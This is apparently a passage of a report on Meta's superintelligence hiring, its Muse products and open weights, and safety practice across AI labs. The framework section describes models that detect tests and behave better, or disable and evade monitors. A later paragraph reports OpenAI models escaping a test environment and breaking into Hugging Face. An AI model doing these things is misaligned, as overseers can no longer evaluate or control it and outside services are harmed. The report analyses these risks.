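None of this rules out the advertising explanation, since data centers can run advertising systems too. By mid-2026, Meta's automated advertising tools were bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $75 billion a year. On Collison's podcast, Zuckerberg raised the question of why Meta would want to build its own models and answered that superintelligence would help Meta "run the company better". He then talked mostly about products and the skills they need. He said Meta trains its models from start to finish "to be good personal agents".

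### Muse and the model weights

Meta launched the Muse app in the US on 8 September 2026. It gives each user an AI agent with its own virtual computer. The agent runs regularly, checks the user's goals and works on them unprompted. Zuckerberg said this was what he had in mind when he described personal superintelligence, according to Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*.

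Wang says Muse began after he and Friedman spent weeks early in 2026 using OpenClaw, an existing personal agent that amazed them. By his account, their team built a prototype in a week or two in February, then spent seven months making it reliable. Fewer than 200 people worked on it. Muse fits the 2025 letter, but the letter was broad enough to fit many other products.

People downloaded the Muse app 2.5 million times in about two weeks. Wang's agent buys him obscure teas from farms in Taiwan and Japan, and Zuckerberg's agent uses cameras to watch his martial arts training and gives him feedback between rounds. Muse is useful and popular, but it is not superintelligence in the usual sense. In *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta described the more capable model it released in October as only "a major leap toward personal superintelligence."

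Muse supports the product half of Goldman's reading, but the advertising half is less certain. Zuckerberg has promised free versions for billions of people and an auction in which users can pay for more computing power. His August 2026 essay never mentions advertising. An agent that shops for people would interest advertisers, and PPC Land asked whose goals would come first when such an agent interacted with Meta's advertising system.

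Meta's decisions about model weights are another test of its promise to give superintelligence to everyone. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who has them can run the model without going through the company. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models, but in the July 2025 letter Zuckerberg wrote that it would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025) saw this as a sign that Meta might release less. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* recounts that Meta then began to favour proprietary models it could charge for.

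In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model that runs on a personal computer. On 15 October it published the weights of the much larger Muse Spark Open, under a licence that lets many developers use it for free but limits commercial use. Running Muse Spark Open at home takes two top-end Apple desktops with about a terabyte of memory between them, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep the stronger Muse Wonder proprietary. Giving away a good model while selling the best one looks like ordinary commercial practice.

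Meta's conduct partly fits both Wang's reading and Goldman's. A company that only wanted better ad targeting would probably not have let its free cash flow fall by 91%, so the ambition to build leading models seems real. But Meta has aimed those models at consumer products, and it is hard to name a decision it would have made differently if it had called its goal "the best personal assistant". Heavy spending on research with no obvious product would be better evidence that Meta is pursuing superintelligence in the usual sense.

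### Whether hiring between labs speeds the race

Hiring could affect the AI race by making the best models improve faster or by bringing other labs closer to the leader. It could easily bring other labs closer without speeding up progress on the best models.

When a researcher like Bansal leaves OpenAI for Meta, Meta gains his labour and knowledge, while OpenAI keeps most of what he taught his colleagues. A Meta executive told Big Technology that by the time of Llama 4, Meta was behind on reasoning and on "mixture of experts", a design that runs only part of a model at a time, which makes large models cheaper to use. The executive credited the recovery to both the new researchers and more computing power.

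DeepSeek and Alibaba had released reasoning models before Meta's recruiting drive, which suggests that hiring OpenAI's staff was not the only way to learn how to build them. Labs can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. Zuckerberg wants the law to protect distillation, and Platformer noted that it lets Meta benefit from the leading labs' innovations. He wrote in the August 2026 essay that rivals copy innovations "within months", but that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". If he is right, hiring OpenAI's staff mainly helped Meta get their know-how sooner.

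Hiring might also speed up AI by pressuring companies to match their rivals' spending. Higher pay alone mostly moves money from shareholders to researchers, but more computing lets labs train larger models and run more experiments. Zuckerberg committed to enormous spending on computing after the new team's progress had encouraged him, so the recruits may have accelerated AI most by making him willing to spend. It is less clear that Meta pushed its rivals to spend more. OpenAI had announced plans to invest $500 billion in data centers with its partners before MSL existed, and Microsoft and Google were already spending tens of billions.

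Moving people also slows work. Chen told OpenAI's staff that it felt as if someone was "breaking into our home". Meta had to rebuild its models from scratch, and the first took about nine months. Newman had predicted that the team would need "a period of acclimation". A startup like Thinking Machines Lab has fewer people who can take over when a cofounder leaves.

These delays are probably temporary, but knowledge that has reached a second lab stays there, so the hiring likely narrowed the gap between Meta and the leaders, at least for a while. It is much harder to tell whether the hiring made the leaders faster, and it may even have slowed OpenAI a little.

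Better evidence would come from comparing how long labs that had hired OpenAI's researchers and labs that hadn't took to reproduce a method after OpenAI first demonstrated it. Measuring disruption would require the planned and actual finishing dates of projects that lost people and of similar projects that didn't. Budget papers could show whether rivals increased their spending in response to Meta or had already planned to. A faster rise in top test scores after the summer of 2025 would be weak evidence, because the labs were also adding computing power at the time. Only the labs hold the most useful records.

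## What the hiring meant for safety work

Reporters covering Meta's 2025 hiring wrote about names, pay and departures, and very little about safety. Apart from Shengjia Zhao's line about alignment, safety came up mainly in Zuckerberg's July letter. Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs* noted that he gave "novel safety concerns" as the reason for his caution about open source.

This omission doesn't show that Meta neglected safety. A reporter with a source on a $300 million offer has little reason to ask who will test the finished model. Meta did hire for safety that summer. On 8 July 2025, TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025) reported that Summer Yue (whose name it misspelled), Scale AI's vice president of research, had joined MSL to work on safety and alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. A year later,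 Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues wrote in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (2026) that Meta had also used the Scale deal to get the best people from Scale's Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Labs. But people who evaluate models are also useful for making models more capable, so this doesn't show that Meta wanted them for safety.

Researchers at rival labs did complain publicly about safety that July, but their complaints were about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI had released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety documentation, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn* (2025). Developers use this documentation to explain which dangerous abilities they tested for and what they found. Without it, outsiders have little information for judging a model's safety. Fortune (2025) reported that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless"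 and a break from "industry best practices". The critics worked for xAI's competitors, but anyone could check whether xAI had published a report.

The critics' own employers didn't do especially well either. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, found that summer that no major company was adequately dealing with the risks. According to a note in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the institute finished scoring in early July and left out Meta's superintelligence announcement. The scores therefore can't show what Meta's new lab changed and are useful mainly as a baseline.

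### Two views of the bidding

Arguments against the bidding are usually about the AI race as a whole rather than Meta's pay. Applied to Meta, the first part of the argument would be roughly that the largest reported offers went to people who make models more capable, which gives young researchers choosing a specialty a financial reason to avoid safety. The second part would be that a company that has spent heavily on these people wants results quickly, so any test that delays a release becomes more expensive. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described the effect of such pressure bluntly in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Researchers interviewed for NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) also said that the leading companies were concentrating on the race while safety fell behind.

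The argument about money is weaker than the argument about pressure to hurry. High pay for one group doesn't have to come out of the safety budget, especially at a company with Meta's advertising revenue, and competition for researchers may raise safety salaries too. The hiring may have added pressure to hurry, but the labs were already racing before Meta started recruiting.

The opposing view is that researchers who can easily find another job can insist on more safety. They can leave a lab they distrust, and labs can hire the expertise they lack. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the 2025 talent war gave top researchers "enormous leverage over their employers". An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives must prioritize safety and accept regulation to keep their best people.

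Her examples come mostly from OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Staff also said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers, and OpenAI later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson instead attributed the company's positions to what it was seeing in its own technology. Executives were also responding to a political backlash, so the researchers probably deserve only part of the credit.

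The people labs are bidding for have most of this leverage, and they mostly build models. Their leverage helps safety only when they care about safety, and it has limits. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

### Where safety researchers moved

Zeff reported one of the clearest cases of a safety researcher changing labs. In late 2025 he wrote for WIRED that Andrea Vallone was leaving OpenAI, according to the Ben's Bites listing *OpenAI confirms Andrea Vallone, the head of an OpenAI safety research team*. Her team worked on how ChatGPT responds to users in crisis. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* cited OpenAI data suggesting that more than a million people talked to ChatGPT about suicide every week.

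Vallone joined Anthropic's alignment team in January 2026. She had spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded the model policy team and worked on GPT-4, GPT-5 and the reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Her new manager, Jan Leike, had left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had taken second place to products. His complaint is not evidence that Vallone left for the same reason.

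Her move kept an experienced researcher in safety work, but OpenAI lost the head of a team whose work affected a huge number of people. Whether users were safer overall depends on who replaced her and what she could do at Anthropic that she couldn't do at OpenAI. Others have since left OpenAI's safety teams. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the head of safety systems, the head of ethics and a former leader of safety teams among the year's departures. Changing labs helps safety only if people like these continue the work elsewhere.

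Meta's largest known safety hire of 2026 came in June, when it recruited Dawn Song, Bo Li and Sanmi Koyejo, the cofounders of the startup Virtue AI, along with other members of their team. Virtue made tools that attack a customer's AI systems to find weaknesses and that block harmful behavior while the systems are running. According to an internal post described in Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026), keeping AI systems "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" was foundational because Meta was releasing AI products to billions of people and building more capable agents.

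This is the best example of Meta buying expertise it wanted more of. Still, Virtue specialized in security, which covers only part of safety. Protecting an agent from attackers doesn't establish that the agent will behave well when nobody is attacking it. Li and Song were to report to Friedman on the product side, while Koyejo joined the researchers at FAIR. Song's job as Meta's vice president of AI research also extends beyond safety. *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026) quotes her on agents that are "economically valuable".

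### Meta's safety framework

Meta now has detailed written rules for dangerous models. It published the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026, alongside its first Muse Spark model. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls this version "significantly updated and more rigorous" than the original.

The framework covers three kinds of catastrophe: chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI. For each, Meta lists outcomes it wants to prevent, works out how a model could help bring them about, and identifies the abilities the model would need. In one scenario, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that a team of human experts would need at least a month to find. Staff test a model without its safeguards to learn the most harm it could do, and Meta then assigns it one of three levels.

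| Risk level | What the tests suggest | What Meta has committed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially help with any of the scenarios | Meta can release it |
| High | Releasing the model could substantially help with at least one | Release it only after tested safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Developing the model further could substantially help with one, or releasing it would make one possible and Meta cannot reduce that risk | Restrict access to the weights, and continue development only after tested safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |

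Loss of control means that people can no longer steer, change or switch off a powerful AI system and have no realistic way to regain that ability. Meta looks for two earlier failures rather than trying to predict every disaster that could follow. The first is losing the ability to test a model properly before release. This could happen if AI speeds up research so much that new abilities appear faster than staff can test for them, or if a model recognizes a test and behaves better than it would in normal use. The second is losing the ability to monitor a model after release, which could happen if it disables its monitors or learns to avoid them.

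The main weakness is that Wang, the chief AI officer, is responsible both for reaching superintelligence quickly and for approving releases. He also oversees the whole process, which the director of alignment and risk, a post Yue held by July 2026, runs under his supervision. Meta does promise the director enough staff, money and computing power in the framework, and a separate governance group reviews the company's practices. The rules for critical models also leave some room for cost, since Meta promises to protect their weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

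OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2026, when it put its safety and research teams under one leader. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left that month. Mark Chen told staff that the change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* cites critics who counter that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product. Chen is probably right that safety staff need to be involved early, but they can be without the head of research having the final decision.

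Meta has applied its framework to real releases. Meta (2026) reported in July that, before safeguards, it could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the high level for both cyberattacks and chemical and biological risks. It rated the loss-of-control risk as moderate or lower. Meta then added safeguards, judged that they had reduced the other risks to moderate or lower, and released the model. Meta made all of these judgements itself, although it does use some outside tests. It ran one from researchers at the University of Maryland and Scale AI on the first Muse Spark, according to the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*.

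Yue was the named contact for the first Muse Spark safety report, so at least one person who joined during the hiring drive has had a substantial part in safety work. It is less clear whether the new staff made the rules stricter, because Meta already had a framework to revise and its models were becoming more capable anyway.

### What AI staff have asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing labs published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing their successors. They didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. They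 worried that a lab that slowed down alone would fall behind less careful rivals, so they wanted a way to check that everyone was slowing down together.

According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zhao, Song and Yue all signed the letter. Meta had hired all three since June 2025, so its recruits include people who want a way to slow the work they do. Amodei and Chen signed too, so the letter had support from management as well as staff. The Decoder noted that the signatories disagreed considerably in their published comments.

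Coxon went further six weeks later. He had worked on pretraining, the first large stage of training a language model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. When he resigned in September, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he considered the safety work inadequate under that much pressure, not fake.

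Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he kept shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes his sincerity easier to believe, but it doesn't make his predictions more accurate. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he feared what the race would lead to. His case fits poorly with the argument that mobility helps, because he decided to leave the industry after working at two labs.

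Two of his colleagues publicly supported parts of his warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marks, who had criticized xAI the year before, wrote in a personal capacity that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports both responses. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

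The letter and the resignation are good evidence that many people building AI want more caution and that some would accept a coordinated slowdown, but not that Meta's hiring changed any lab's safety priorities. Coxon's complaint was about OpenAI and Anthropic. The letter followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The resignation and the letter came about a year after Meta's recruiting drive, by which time models had become much more capable and OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

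Safety staff had also been leaving OpenAI well before Meta's offers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained by August 2024. Meta's hiring can't have started that decline, though it could have made it worse. Testing that would require knowing how much staff time and computing power each lab gave to safety before and after the summer of 2025. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, but it dissolved the team the following year.
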